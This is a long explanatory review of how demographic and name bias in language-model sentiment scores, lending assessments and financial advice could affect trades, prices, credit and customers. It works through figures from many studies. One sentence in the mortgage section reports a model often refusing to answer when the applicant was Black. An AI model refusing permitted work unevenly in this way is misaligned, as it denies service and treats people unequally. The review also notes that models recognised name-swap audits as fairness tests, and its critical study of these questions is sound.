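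The results for true claims also rest on only 23 examples. The other 121 of the 144 claims, all taken from the fact-checking website Snopes, were false. If a model labels 17 claims as true and is right about 12 of them, its F1 for true claims is 2 × 12 / (17 + 23), or 0.60. If adding "Chinese" to the scenario makes it reject one of those 12, F1 falls to 2 × 11 / (16 + 23), or about 0.56. Averaging over 22 models helps only partly, because they all classified the same 23 claims, and one oddly worded claim could affect many of their scores.

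The reversals between roles still suggest that testing only one role can be misleading. A tester who tried only retail investors might conclude that the models do worse when the person is Muslim, and one who tried only company owners might conclude the opposite.

### Whose posts reach the score

A sentiment index can treat foreign companies differently even if the model scores every post correctly. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (Akimitsu and Hounyo, 2026) studies English-language Twitter posts about US-listed companies headquartered in the United States or abroad. It argues that the investors who know a foreign company best live in its home country and are less likely to post about it on English-language Twitter. An index built from those posts would leave out many of the best-informed views.

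Akimitsu and Hounyo's main test concerns noise, which they measure as the variation in a company's daily sentiment within a quarter. For American companies, noisier sentiment was followed by larger share losses the next quarter in 78% of quarters between 2018 and 2024. For foreign companies, this held in only 48% of quarters. They treat a steady link between noise and later losses as a sign of a reliable signal, but it is an indirect one at best, because noise no longer predicted losses once they accounted for how volatile the shares already were.

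They also calculate a more direct index of quality:

signal quality = days in the quarter with at least one tweet / (volatility of daily sentiment)²

If people tweeted about a company on 60 days and its daily sentiment had a volatility of 0.2, the index would be 60 / 0.2², or 1,500. The researchers sorted companies into three groups by how much trading appeared to come from well-informed investors. Foreign companies had a lower median index than American ones in all three groups, by 17% in the group with the least trading from well-informed investors, 16% in the middle group and 7% in the group with the most.

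That gap could simply reflect how many people tweet about a company, rather than who they are. When fewer people tweet, more days have no tweets, and each day's average is based on fewer posts and so varies more. Both effects lower the index, even if the people posting are experts.

The evidence about the posters is also indirect. Akimitsu and Hounyo had totals from a data vendor rather than individual accounts, so they couldn't see where anyone lived. They estimate that repeat authors, who post about the same stock more than once in a day, were more common for foreign companies. In their model, both specialists and automated accounts post repeatedly, so a higher proportion of repeat authors could mean more expertise or more spam.

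Traders would likely get more mistaken signals about foreign companies rather than consistently lower scores, because a noisy average crosses a fixed buy or sell threshold by accident more often. Swapping names or countries in the posts would not reveal this problem, because it comes from views that are missing from the data.

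## From a biased score to trades, prices and harm

When a trading rule uses a cutoff, a small change in a score can determine whether a trade happens. Changing "he" to "she" in the invented lukewarm headline lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.30. Suppose a fund buys $1 million of a company's shares whenever the score is above 0.35. It would buy if the headline said "he" but not if it said "she", although the news is the same.

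Under such a rule, a score's distance from the cut-off matters more than the size of the shift. The enthusiastic headline's score fell much further than the lukewarm one's, from 0.85 to 0.50, but the fund still buys. If the fund instead bought in proportion to the score, it would buy about a fifth less after the lukewarm headline and two-fifths less after the enthusiastic one.

Some funds rank companies by sentiment score and buy only those at the top, such as the top tenth. If a model lowered only the scores of companies run by women, some of those companies would drop out of the top tenth and other companies would take their places.

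### Averaging removes noise but not bias

Most systems average the scores of several articles before they trade. Averaging reduces random errors, which push some scores up and others down, but it does not reduce a bias that pushes every score in the same direction.

Suppose the right score for a company's news is 0.38, and each article's score misses it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows how often the average score would be above 0.35, with and without a penalty of 0.08 on every article.

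| Articles averaged | Chance of a purchase without the penalty | Chance of a purchase with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 40% |
| 4 | 62% | 31% |
| 25 | 77% | 11% |
| 100 | 93% | 1% |

With one article, the penalty lowers the chance of a purchase by 16 percentage points. With 100 articles, it lowers it by more than 90 points, because too little noise remains to lift a penalised company's score above the cut-off. Averaging therefore makes the signal more reliable, but it also makes a small bias more likely to determine whether a company near the cut-off is bought.

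The table assumes that the errors are independent, but news sites often reprint the same agency story, so averaging removes less noise in practice. The penalty also has less effect if only some of the articles mention the chief executive.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured both random and systematic errors in general models, though not for identity terms. Two small models rated about 600 filings and earnings calls from large US companies as bearish, neutral or bullish. When the models read the same text again, the rating changed for 7.0% of filings and 5.7% of calls. When another model, GPT-5.4 mini, summarised the text first, the rating changed for 31.5% of filings and 24.9% of calls. Some summarising models shifted ratings towards bullish and others towards bearish. Repeated readings would average out the random changes but not these shifts. Merging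 in a summary from a second model reduced the share of filings with changed ratings from 31.5% to 25.6%.

### Returns with the company's name hidden

*Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) provides some evidence that the effect of a name on a score carries through to trading results. Glasserman and Lin tested GPT-3.5, a general model that is now obsolete. The model rated each headline as good news (1), bad news (−1) or unclear (0) for the company's shares. The simulated strategy averaged each company's ratings, bought shares in companies with a positive average, bet against those with a negative one, and held each position for about a day.

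Glasserman and Lin then replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and reran the strategy. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Period | Source of headlines | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 to September 2021 | Web search | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
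| January 2015 to September 2021 | Thomson Reuters | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | Web search | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| October 2021 to December 2022 | Thomson Reuters | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

Hiding the names raised returns in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference is significant at the 5% level. That one comes from the years that the model's training data covered, and the later period is the fairer test. If the difference is real, it is large. It amounts to 3.1 basis points a day, or nearly 8 percentage points over a year, before trading costs. (The paper's text gives 4.37, which is the difference between the standard deviations.)

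Glasserman and Lin think the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with how it classified headlines about that company. One headline reported that Facebook did not plan to extend European privacy law to the rest of the world. GPT-3.5 classified it as good news when the company's name was shown and as bad news when the name was hidden. Facebook's shares fell by 0.6%.

The model also took positions in larger companies. In the later period, the companies it would buy were worth $46 billion on average and those it would bet against $70 billion, compared with $32 billion for companies in the news that it would not trade. This may be because large companies produce clearer news, but it also fits the evidence that models are more confident about larger companies.

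These results concern company names, not demographic groups. If changing a pronoun shifted a model's scores, the shift would feed into trades in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### How biased investors could move a price

If enough money follows scores that are biased against a company, the missing purchases could lower its share price. Nakagawa and colleagues, who measured company-name bias in seven general models, adapted an economic model from De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) to show how this might work. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, the 1989 paper, describes "noise traders", people who mistake meaningless signals for information.

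The model has two assets that pay the same fixed income, r, each period. The safe asset always costs 1. The risky asset would also cost 1 if nobody were biased, but its quantity is fixed, so its price depends on demand. A share μ of investors is biased and overestimates the risky asset's next price by an amount b, which varies from period to period around a long-run average, B. The other investors know how prices behave and make no systematic error.

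The price follows in four steps:

1. Each investor compares the income and resale price expected from the risky asset with what the same money would earn in the safe one.
2. Investors hold more of the risky asset when the expected gain is larger, and less when the resale price is more uncertain. Biased investors add b to the expected gain, so they hold more than the others when b is positive and less when it is negative.
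3. The price settles where all the holdings add up to the available quantity. Biased investors make up only a share μ of the market, so their error enters the price as μb. It is also divided by 1 + r, because it concerns the next period's price.
4. The resale price will depend on the bias of investors in the next period, whose own resale price will depend on the period after that, and so on. A lasting bias therefore enters the price again for every future period.

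The result is:

price = 1 + μ(b − B)/(1 + r) + μB/r − risk discount

The 1 is the price without bias. The next term is the effect of biased investors being temporarily more optimistic or pessimistic than usual. The term μB/r is the effect of their average bias, added up over all future periods. The risk discount exists because nobody knows how optimistic biased investors will be when it is time to sell. It grows with investors' dislike of risk, with the variance of the bias, and with the square of μ, so doubling the share of biased investors quadruples it.

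Suppose 20% of investors are biased, the bias is 0.01 and the interest rate is 5%. If we ignore the risk discount, a temporary bias adds 0.2 × 0.01 / 1.05, or about 0.002, to a price near 1. A lasting bias adds 0.2 × 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.04, which is 21 times as much. A negative bias of the same size would lower the price by the same amounts.

The 0.04 figure applies only if the bias never ends. If a model scores a company lower because its chief executive is a woman, the penalty should end when she leaves. If periods are years and everyone expects the bias to last five years, only the first five terms of the sum count, and the effect is about 0.009. An error about a single day's news is closer to the passing case.

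The bias in this formula is an error in a price forecast, not in a sentiment score. Nakagawa and colleagues use the same symbol for both, but they don't measure how much a one-point change in the score changes a price forecast. The formula therefore can't convert the biases they found in GPT-4o or Claude into price effects.

Other assumptions are also strong. Investors hold the asset for one period, can bet against it without limit, and all dislike risk to the same degree. Future income is certain, and the share of biased investors never changes. Nakagawa and colleagues suggest reading the biased investors as language models and the unbiased ones as skilled human analysts, though such analysts are probably biased too.

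Their version of the risk discount has two problems. They let the variance of the bias change over time, but their formula gives that variance an average of zero, which is possible only if the bias never varies. The discount in the main text also differs from the one in the appendix by a factor of two. De Long's version keeps the variance constant and avoids both problems. The terms for passing and lasting bias are the same in both versions.

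### Share returns after biased scores

Nakagawa and colleagues also tested whether bias was linked to share prices. They compared companies whose scores rose when the prompt named them with companies whose scores fell, and measured abnormal returns over 1, 10, 30 and 60 trading days after each results announcement. They did this for seven models, making 28 comparisons in total.

Three of the 28 differences reach the 10% significance level, about as many as chance would produce if there were no link. With GPT-3.5, the favoured companies did 1.40 percentage points better over 60 days, the only difference significant at the 5% level. With Claude 3 Haiku, they did 1.51 points better over 30 days and 1.89 points better over 60. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the favoured companies did worse in all four periods, but none of these differences was significant.

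Even a clear link between the name effect and later returns wouldn't have shown that the models moved prices. The announcements date from 2019 to 2023, and six of the seven models came out in 2024, so nobody could have traded on those six models' scores at the time. At most, the test can show whether the name effect contains information about later returns, and look-ahead bias could produce such a link.

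### Would other traders correct the price?

One objection is that mispricing lets unbiased traders profit. If biased traders push a share worth $100 down to $96, others can buy it and wait. Their purchases push the price back up, and the biased traders lose money until they change their methods or run out of funds. De Long and colleagues trace this argument to the economists Milton Friedman and Eugene Fama.

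They reply that correcting a price is risky, even for someone who is right about its value. Suppose a fund manager buys at $96, the biased traders become gloomier, and the price falls to $90. If her clients then withdraw their money, she has to sell at a loss of $6 a share. Knowing this could happen, she buys less, so part of the mispricing remains. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage. They matter most for managers whose clients judge them every few months, and much less for investors who can wait several years.

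De Long and colleagues also dispute that biased traders must go broke. Traders who are too optimistic hold more of the risky asset, and they can earn higher average returns because they bear more of the risk that their own changes of mood create. This doesn't help traders who are too pessimistic about companies run by women, since they hold fewer of those shares.

The reply is also weaker for single companies. De Long and colleagues treat the risky asset as the whole stock market, and say that other traders would remove unrelated errors about individual shares that are small relative to the market. A fund can buy a hundred unfairly underpriced shares, and if their prices move independently, gains on some will offset losses on others. A bias against one company because of its name should therefore have little lasting effect.

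A bias against every company from one country, or every company run by a woman, would be harder to correct because the shares might all fall together. But if the group makes up a small part of the market, many investors could each buy a little without much risk. An unfairly low price is also easier to correct than an unfairly high one, because investors only have to buy shares, not borrow them to sell. The price effect of a demographic penalty is therefore probably well below the 4% in the example.

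### When many traders use similar models

The correction also depends on enough traders being free of the bias. If many firms score news with the same few models, their scores may be wrong in the same direction, and less money may be available to trade against the error.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models from different companies make independent errors. From February to November 2026, Zhang collected daily "buy" and "sell" calls from three general models (Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek) on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly in technology. All three made a call on the same share on 189 occasions. The calls were unanimous buys on 97.0% of these occasions in calm markets and 95.6% after a market fall.

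A call counted as an error if the share moved the wrong way over roughly the next month. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, where 1 means they are always wrong together. Zhang converts this into an effective number of independent voters:

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) ≈ 1.03

So three models gave little more information than one. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, while three independent models of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%.

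The correlation partly follows from the models' optimism. If all three nearly always produce a "buy" call, they will usually all be wrong when a share falls, even if they reach their calls in different ways. The 189 occasions are also a minority. Claude made 1,109 calls, and on most of those at least one of the other models gave neither "buy" nor "sell". DeepSeek was less one-sided, with 27.5% of its calls being "sell", against 8.5% for Gemini and 1.8% for Claude.

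The shared error here is optimism about large companies, not bias about gender or origin. Evidence on whether models share demographic biases is mixed. Hadj Kacem and colleagues found heavy overlap among three small classifiers, though two may have been the same model, and almost none between FinMA and FinGPT. In the Lund thesis, FinBERT and RoBERTa favoured opposite regions. If traders use models with opposite biases, some of the effect on prices will cancel out.

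ChatGPT outages provide a stronger test of whether shared models synchronise trading. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, comparing trading in each five-minute interval with trading in the same shares at the same time on the previous five trading days. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that a fair number of them were using ChatGPT to decide what to trade.

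Shares also moved together less during outages. A single common pattern explained 11.4% of the variation in returns across the market, down from 17.0% on normal days. Volatility fell by 9.0%, and the part of it common to the whole market fell by 27.5%. Some of that drop may reflect less trading.

On normal days, after small investors sold heavily, prices tended to fall further within minutes and recover within about three days, as one would expect if the investors had overreacted together. There was no similar reversal after heavy buying. He's study has no data on individual accounts or on what people asked ChatGPT, so it can't show which answers led to the selling.

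Shared models can also make prices more accurate by helping more traders understand the news. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption*, which also uses ChatGPT outages, finds signs that prices absorbed information more slowly while the service was down. In its theoretical model, wider use of language models first makes markets more efficient and then less so, because the errors traders share eventually outweigh the better information.

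Biased trades could also pass the bias on to later models. If traders sell a company's shares because a model penalised the word "she", and their selling lowers the price, a later model trained on price-based labels could learn the same penalty.

### Who could lose

None of these studies documents a case in which demographic bias in a sentiment model moved a price. Hadj Kacem and colleagues, for example, measured changes in labels but didn't test whether those changes affected trades. Such a case would be hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know which model a trader uses. Researchers could look for one by checking whether shares in companies run by women rise relative to those of similar companies when a widely used model is offline. For now, the harms described below are possibilities.

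Companies would lose mainly when they sell new shares. Suppose a company has 90 million shares worth $10 each and wants to raise $100 million. At a fair price it issues 10 million new shares. If bias lowers the price by 4%, to $9.60, it has to issue about 10.4 million. Once the price recovers, the original shareholders' stake is worth about $3.7 million less than it would have been, and the buyers of the new shares have gained that amount. The company might cancel a project instead of selling shares at the lower price. A mispricing that lasts one day does the company little harm unless it is selling shares that day.

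*The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987), an earlier version of their theory, argues that markets dominated by short-term traders are worse at directing capital. It adds that a company may become more valuable by leaving the stock market, because traders' moods would no longer affect it. A company that biased models persistently underrated could also leave, but it would lose an important source of funding.

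Executives often receive part of their pay in shares. One who sells shares worth $5 million at a 4% discount loses $200,000. But if the company sets her next award in dollars, she receives more shares at the low price and gains if the price recovers. Damage to her reputation may last longer. A board that sees weak sentiment scores or a falling share price after appointing a woman may conclude that investors don't trust her. Weak scores could have this effect even if no one trades on them.

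Investors who use biased scores would miss good companies and sell some shares too cheaply. Much of the money they lost would go to whoever took the other side of the trade. Small investors may be more exposed than large funds, which can compare several models and check companies' accounts. People who hold the whole market through an index fund would lose little, because they don't choose between companies.

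If investors relied on sentiment scores that were unfairly low for one country, its government might have to pay a higher interest rate to borrow. An extra 0.1 percentage points on $10 billion of debt would cost it $10 million a year.

### The $4.2 billion estimate for Africa

The best-known figure for this kind of harm concerns human journalism, not language models. *The cost of media stereotypes to Africa* (2024), by the advocacy group Africa No Filter and the consultancy africapractice, estimates that stereotypes in global media could be costing African countries up to $4.2 billion a year in interest.

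Africa No Filter's *Stereotypical media narratives deprive Africa and FDI community of – $4.2 billion annually* (2024) is the press release for a study that compared coverage of elections in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt with coverage of Malaysia, Denmark and Thailand. It reports that 88% of articles about Kenya during its election period were negative, against 48% for Malaysia. Drawing on academic work, the researchers assumed that a 10% improvement in media sentiment lowers interest rates by 1%. They calculated that the four African countries could save up to 0.14% of GDP a year, and extended the result to the continent.

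The $4.2 billion is 0.14% of $3 trillion, roughly the GDP of all Africa. So the estimate seems to apply the highest saving to every country, including those that borrow little from international investors. The meaning of "1%" is also unclear. Cutting a 10% interest rate by 1% gives 9.9%, while cutting it by one percentage point gives 9% and saves ten times as much.

The comparison between countries is weak too. The press release describes the seven countries as having similar risk profiles, but Denmark, unlike Nigeria, is one of the safest borrowers in the world. africapractice's page for *The cost of stereotypes to Africa* contrasts Egypt's average bond yield of 15% with Thailand's 2.5%, but Egypt has had much higher inflation and a falling currency, which would raise its yields whatever journalists wrote. The page also states that 88% of global news articles about Kenya are negative, but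 omits that the figure covers an election period.

Negative coverage isn't necessarily stereotyped, either. A disputed vote count or a violent election campaign produces bad news about any country, and may give lenders good reason to worry. To estimate the cost of stereotypes, researchers would need to compare coverage of similar events in different countries, then separate the effect of its tone from the effects of debt, inflation and political risk. Without that analysis, the $4.2 billion figure is an advocate's upper estimate.

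A sentiment model with no bias of its own could still pass on unfairness in coverage to investors, because an accurate model gives harsher stories lower scores. A test with counterfactual pairs would not detect this.

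## Text-reading models in lending and customer screening

Banks also use text-reading software to decide whom to lend to and whom to accept as a customer. A mistake can lead a bank to refuse someone a mortgage or an account. Text can affect these decisions in at least four ways, but only one of them, corporate credit monitoring, normally uses a sentiment model.

| Use | What the software reads | What it produces |
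|---|---|---|
| Corporate credit monitoring | News about companies that have borrowed | A sentiment score or a warning |
| Adverse media screening | News about a customer or applicant | Possible links to crime |
| Loan-text scoring | The applicant's own explanation of the loan | An estimate of the chance of repayment |
| Assessment by a language model | The whole application | A decision, a rating or an interest rate |

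To monitor corporate loans, a bank scores news about the borrowers much as a trader would, and a low score can prompt a loan officer to review the loan. If the bank reviews any borrower whose score falls below 0.30, the change from "he" to "she" that lowered Halden Motors' score from 0.40 to 0.29 would trigger a review. That does little harm if the officer checks the accounts and finds them sound, but it could do more harm if the bank automatically cuts the company's credit. Small private companies are more exposed because fewer articles go into their average.

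Loan-text scoring uses applicants' own written explanations of why they want the money. A model trained on past loans can learn which wording went with repayment. Suppose two people with the same income want $5,000 to repair a van, and one writes in her second language. If past borrowers who wrote like her defaulted more often because they earned less, the model may lower her score. A lender that adds this score to a separate score for income then counts low income twice. Testing the model by changing identity terms in her text might not reveal the problem, because the text may not contain any.

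### How a news search can cost someone an account

Banks search for negative news to identify customers who may be involved in crimes such as money laundering. *Negative News Screening FAQs*, guidance from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, describes searches that combine a name with words such as "bribe". Banks choose which crimes to look for and whether to act on an allegation, a charge or only a conviction.

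A sentiment score would be a poor substitute for these categories because an article about a fraud is negative whether the customer committed it or lost money to it. The guidance, by contrast, lists being the plaintiff in a case as a reason to dismiss an alert.

Suppose a cleaner called Maria Garcia applies for an account, and prosecutors have charged a different Maria Garcia with tax fraud. A false match could lead to a refusal like this:

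1. The bank's software searches the news, or a commercial database, for her name. Gherson's *How to correct inaccurate information about you on a compliance database*, a law firm's guide, explains that such databases combine media reports with public records and sanctions lists.
2. The software finds the article about the other woman and raises an alert.
3. An employee or an automatic rule compares other details. A different date of birth would normally clear her, but the article may not give one.
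4. If nothing rules out the match, the alert goes to a specialist, who can ask her for more documents.
5. If the bank decides that the remaining risk isn't worth the effort, it refuses the account. For an existing customer, it may close the account instead.

Customers who bring in little money are at a disadvantage in the last two steps. BankTech quotes Micah Willibrand of Accuity as saying that most matches in sanctions screening are false and that banks rarely compare enough details to rule them out. He says banks see little reason to make the effort for someone who only wants a basic account. Accuity sells screening products, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

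Mistakes are also hard to reverse. According to Gherson's *Have compliance databases gone too far?*, database providers tell subscribers to check entries themselves, so a bank that skips this step may rely on unverified information. In the UK, Which?'s *Locked out* reports that customers who win a complaint about a closed account usually get compensation and an apology, but very rarely get the account back.

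### Why false matches and alerts can be unequal

The best official evidence on unequal name matching is *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021), from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It concerns credit reports and background checks, but the same problem arises in news searches. It warns that false matches are likely to be more common for Hispanic, Asian and Black people because surnames are less varied in those groups. In the United States, it takes 26 surnames to cover a quarter of the Hispanic population and 319 to cover a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. If the names within each set were equally common, two randomly chosen Hispanic people would be about 12 times as likely as two non-Hispanic white people to share one of those names.

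The CFPB withdrew this opinion in May 2025, but that doesn't affect the census figures behind it. The opinion also describes Cortez v. Trans Union, in which a credit reporting company linked a woman to a name on the US government's sanctions list, even though the company's own files showed that she was not the person listed.

Names from non-Latin alphabets are also hard to match. The Wolfsberg Group notes that one name can have several spellings in Latin letters, such as Tchaikovsky and Chaykovskiy. A bank that accepts all the variants will find more of the people it is screening for, but it will also wrongly flag more people.

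Uneven crime reporting could lead to unequal treatment even if the bank matched every news story to the right customer. Suppose police investigate 100 customers from each of two equally large groups, and newspapers name 60 from the first group and 20 from the second. The bank then gets three times as many correct alerts about the first group. If each story about the first group also matches five innocent customers in that group, and each story about the second group matches one in that group, the bank gets 300 false alerts about the first group and 20 about the second.

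Acting only on convictions would remove some of these alerts, since many investigations end without a conviction, but it wouldn't help an innocent person who shares a name with someone convicted.

### Mortgage applications that differ only by race

A general language model can also read a whole loan application and recommend a decision. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, tested this with 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. GPT-4 Turbo, now obsolete, decided whether to approve each loan and chose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

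The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. A white applicant's credit score would have to fall about 120 points to reduce the chance of approval as much, or about 30 points to raise the interest rate as much.

The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the estimated gaps were 13.3 percentage points in approval rates and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 in extra interest over 30 years.

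Lenders are unlikely to tell a model an applicant's race, and US law bars them from using it in lending decisions. A later version of the paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), therefore replaced the stated race with names that most people perceive as Black or white. Another test used the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state.

| What the prompt contained | Gap in approvals (percentage points) | Gap in interest rates (percentage points) |
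|---|---|---|
| Stated race | −8.5 | +0.35 |
| Stated race and an instruction to "use no bias" | About 0 | +0.14 |
| Name | −1.3 | +0.10 |
| City | −0.3 (not significant) | +0.06 |

Bowen and colleagues also tested how seven other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta responded to an applicant's stated race. All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five approved them less often. Meta's two models approved nearly everyone, which left little room for a gap in approvals. Anthropic's larger model, Claude 3 Opus, had a wider approval gap than its smaller one and often refused to answer when the applicant was Black.

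*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that differences in risk explain most of the racial gap in US lenders' denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remains, and risks missing from the data explain at least some of it. GPT-4 Turbo's gap was several times as large as this remaining gap when the prompt stated the applicant's race, but about the same size when the prompt gave only a name.

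It is unclear whether the higher interest rates reflect a real difference in risk. In slides on the same project, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report no significant difference in late payments between Black and white borrowers in a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans. But the margin of error was about eight percentage points, and only about 10% of borrowers fell behind, so the sample could have missed a substantial difference. There is clearer evidence that stating a borrower's race changed the model's recommendations. When the prompt stated race, the model recommended interest rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers, after adjustment for credit score, debt and the size of the loan relative to the property's value. When the prompt omitted race, the gap was 0.06 points and not significant.

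Telling the model to "use no bias" removed the gap in approvals and about 60% of the gap in interest rates. Telling it to comply with fair lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and about 30% of the interest rate gap.

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) warn that such instructions may hide a bias without removing it. In their simplest test, they gave open models only an applicant's race and credit score. One model, Mistral, set higher interest rates for Black applicants with low scores, yet it was also more confident about approving them. So the direction of a model's bias can depend on the question it is asked.

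### Neighbourhoods and reasons for refusal

A neighbourhood's racial makeup can also affect the decision. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had refused, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They made a second version of each, placing the same applicant in a mostly white area with a similar average income in the same city region. The prompt gave the percentage of minority residents but not the applicant's race.

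Three of the four small open models tested refused the version of the application from the minority area significantly more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama 3.1, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5. The fourth, Mistral, had a gap of 0.6 points, but its reasons for refusal differed by area. When it refused both versions of applications from Hispanic areas of New York, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can do little about, in 51.3% of cases for the Hispanic area and 7.7% for the white one.

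The finance model also blamed credit history more often in some minority areas, although the prompt contained no information about it.

Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. Telling Llama 3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. Agarwal and colleagues note that they didn't use the prompt format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions. They also had no credit scores for the applications, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood than they would with a complete application.

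Conventional scoring has similar problems. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested a simple statistical model on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. The model used no sensitive attributes and read no text, yet it approved applicants from a marginalised group at about two-thirds the rate of others. A gap between groups in a language model's decisions is therefore not enough reason to prefer an older method.

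### A test on newer models

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear racial penalty in five much newer general models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They tested the models on 12 invented applications each for jobs, consumer credit and emergency medical care, changing only the applicant's name. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, and ranked them in groups of four.

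An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran's main planned test, on Black and white job applicants, did not find this reversal in hiring. They also planned 36 comparisons covering three fields, four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) and three types of question. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

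Black applicants received slightly higher lending ratings than white applicants, by an average of 0.045 points (95% interval 0.016 to 0.074). The difference would be significant on its own, but not after the correction. Approval decisions showed no detectable difference. The ranking test was less informative because it could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.13 places, about twice the largest penalty in the earlier study.

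Asking for ratings instead of a ranking made no detectable difference to how any group fared. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference between those two effects could be due to chance, so the paper's title overstates its evidence.

The models always gave equal ranks to four applications that differed only in the names. When asked in a separate session what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A lender that checks a model only with comparisons this obvious will learn little about how it ranks real applicants.

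### Why the two experiments disagree

The way the prompts signalled race probably explains much of the disagreement. Bowen's approval gap fell from 8.5 to 1.3 points when the prompts used names instead of stating race, and Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. The large gaps in Agarwal's study fit this explanation, because its prompts stated the percentage of minority residents, which is a much clearer signal than a name.

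The choice of applications may also matter, because a small bias changes only borderline decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 credit applications, and the models approved 56% of them. Few of the 12 may have been borderline. Bowen's sample was much more varied and showed the widest gaps among weaker applicants. Agarwal's applicants had all already been refused by a lender.

Vohra and Ravikiran also didn't ask for an interest rate, the outcome on which all eight of Bowen's models treated Black applicants worse. A model could approve two applicants equally often and still give one of them a higher rate.

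Finally, the models in the newer test may be less biased, since they came out about two years after the ones Bowen tested. Bowen's comparison gives some reason to doubt this, because the more advanced Claude model had the wider approval gap. Running Bowen's 1,000 applications through the newer models, once with stated race and once with names, would show how much of the change comes from the models.

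## Unequal investment advice from language models

People also use language models for advice on their own money. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and found that 48% had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

Bias can enter this advice through the way a tool assesses companies or the way it treats clients. If a sentiment model unfairly gives lower scores to companies run by women, a tool that picks shares by sentiment will steer all its clients away from them. A tool might also infer who a client is from what they write and, for example, give a woman a different portfolio from a man with the same finances.

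Nearly all the evidence concerns advice that changes with the client, and it comes from general chatbots rather than sentiment models. Nobody seems to have traced how a biased sentiment score affects a recommendation. The effect would probably be small in ordinary chatbots, which mostly recommend broad funds. When people in Choukhmane's simulations held individual shares, the shares averaged only 2–3% of their wealth. An app that picks single shares or country funds from news scores would pass on more of the bias.

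### Separating the question from the answer

Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to a chatbot. One described their finances, one asked how much to spend, and one asked how to invest. The researchers dropped respondents whose answers were vague or looked AI-written, which left 952. They sent the messages to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a smaller model turned its written advice into dollar amounts.

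They then simulated 1,000 lives. Each year, every simulated person sends messages to the model and follows its advice. The messages were written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the figures changed to fit the simulated person. Wages, job losses and market returns are the same in every run, so any difference in wealth between runs comes from the messages and the model's answers.

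When the simulation used only women's messages, people held 2.94 percentage points less of their wealth in shares than when it used only men's. At age 60 they had $60,000, or 4.1%, less. The amounts they saved were nearly identical.

That gap could arise because women ask different questions, or because the model answers the same question differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated:

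change in share of wealth in diversified share funds = D × (a woman wrote it) + S × (it says "I am a woman") + an average for similar people + error

D measures what women write regardless of the label, while S measures how the model responds to the label regardless of who wrote the message. The researchers did the same with race. The ranges in the table are calculated from their published standard errors.

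| Comparison | Effect of the writer, D (points) | Effect of the label, S (points) | 95% range for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 | −0.54 | −0.83 to −0.25 |
| Black and white | +0.66 | +0.03 | −0.32 to +0.38 |
| Asian and white | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.51 to +0.19 |

About two-thirds of the gender gap therefore comes from what people write and about one-third from the model. If the two estimates are independent, the model's share could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half.

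The Stanford Graduate School of Business, where one of the researchers works, reports that women more often used words such as "family", "grocery" and "loan", which drew advice to keep more money in safe or easily accessible forms. Men more often wrote "portfolio", "strategy" or "crypto" and got more aggressive suggestions.

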